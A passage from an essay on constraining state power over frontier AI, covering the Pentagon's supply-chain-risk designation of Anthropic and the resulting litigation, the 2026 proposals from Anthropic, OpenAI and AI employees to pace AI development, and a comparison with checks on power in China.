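Patell and Guest suggest requiring consultation before any use of force against a foreign state, setting firm deadlines for reports on covert action, and ending a rule that lets the Pentagon brief only a handful of members of Congress on its most secret weapons programs. These changes would impose little burden and would make a secret attack harder to prepare, though a president might still ignore them. Courts would probably not step in, because American judges usually avoid ruling on whether a war is legal.

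### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government gets its most capable AI from private companies, which could refuse to supply it. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

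In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood as of mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

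Together, the rulings give a company some protection when it criticizes the government, but little power to decide what the government does. The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for anyone who wants to write sovereignty into model specifications. If a supplier's influence over a model is a security risk, then a model trained by its maker to refuse certain military orders is presumably a security risk too.

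The Pentagon also had alternatives, since in 2025 it had made similar awards, worth up to $200 million each, to Google, OpenAI and xAI. A refusal by all four companies would be much harder to get around, but each would be tempted to take the business the others had turned down. The government might also try to compel them under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. It is unclear whether the act could force a company to retrain a model.

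Employees have sometimes had more influence over their own company than over the government. In 2018 several thousand Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Employees and soldiers will probably both lose leverage as AI does more of their work. Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country.

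### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28, 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a common pace themselves and let third parties verify it.

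In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also called for slower progress that month so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to move ahead, express optimism and regulate themselves.

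*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a two-part commentary, describes how the law would work. Companies would have to assess models they use only internally, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. An agency would hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

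The law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

On the same day, November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on these limits and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity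 of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words, so a lower number means better prediction.

Critics attacked the proposals from opposite directions. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought OpenAI's evolving limits amounted to no limits. Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's plan got a "chilly reception outside Anthropic." Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture," meaning that established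 companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

### Would they limit the state?

The employees' letter comes closest to a limit on states, because several countries could use the tools the employees request. The White House accord covers only companies, as would OpenAI's limits unless governments adopted them. Amodei's law would make the government stronger in one respect, because it would let an agency block or allow training runs. A president who wanted a decisive advantage could press that agency to allow one.

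Limits on companies would still slow the state as long as it relied on their models. A 90-day wait is more than 40 percent of a seven-month lead, so repeated waits could use up much of the American advantage if Chinese companies didn't wait too. Amodei's plan is meant to make the leader more careful without giving up the lead. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on China while seeking a safety agreement with it.

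Delaying a model's release does not necessarily keep its capabilities from the government. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography months before they told the public, and the models that found them are still unreleased.

### A leading China

Many of these checks would be weaker or absent in China. The Communist Party controls the courts and the army, and no legislature or newspaper can openly oppose it. In 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the president's term limits by 2,958 votes to two. A 2017 law requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work, so a Chinese laboratory that asked for the same assurances as Anthropic would have little hope of winning in court.

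The Chinese Communist Party does restrain its companies when it thinks they threaten its control, and it might slow down an AI system it did not trust, but that would protect foreigners only by accident. Rivals would also find Chinese politics harder to read than American politics, which by Ikenberry's reasoning would make Chinese promises less convincing. But China does not change presidents every four or eight years. The United States has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal, each under a later president than the one who agreed to it.

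China has bound itself, at least in words, by promising since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it backed the promise by storing most warheads away from their missiles, which made a surprise attack harder to prepare. Outside analysts believe it has begun to keep some warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, so other states now have to take the promise more on trust.

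Of the measures above, deposits and hardware guarantees depend least on a country's politics. Chinese companies already rent chips abroad, which gives China something like an involuntary deposit, since the chips' owners could cut off access. This deposit will matter less as Huawei makes more chips in China.
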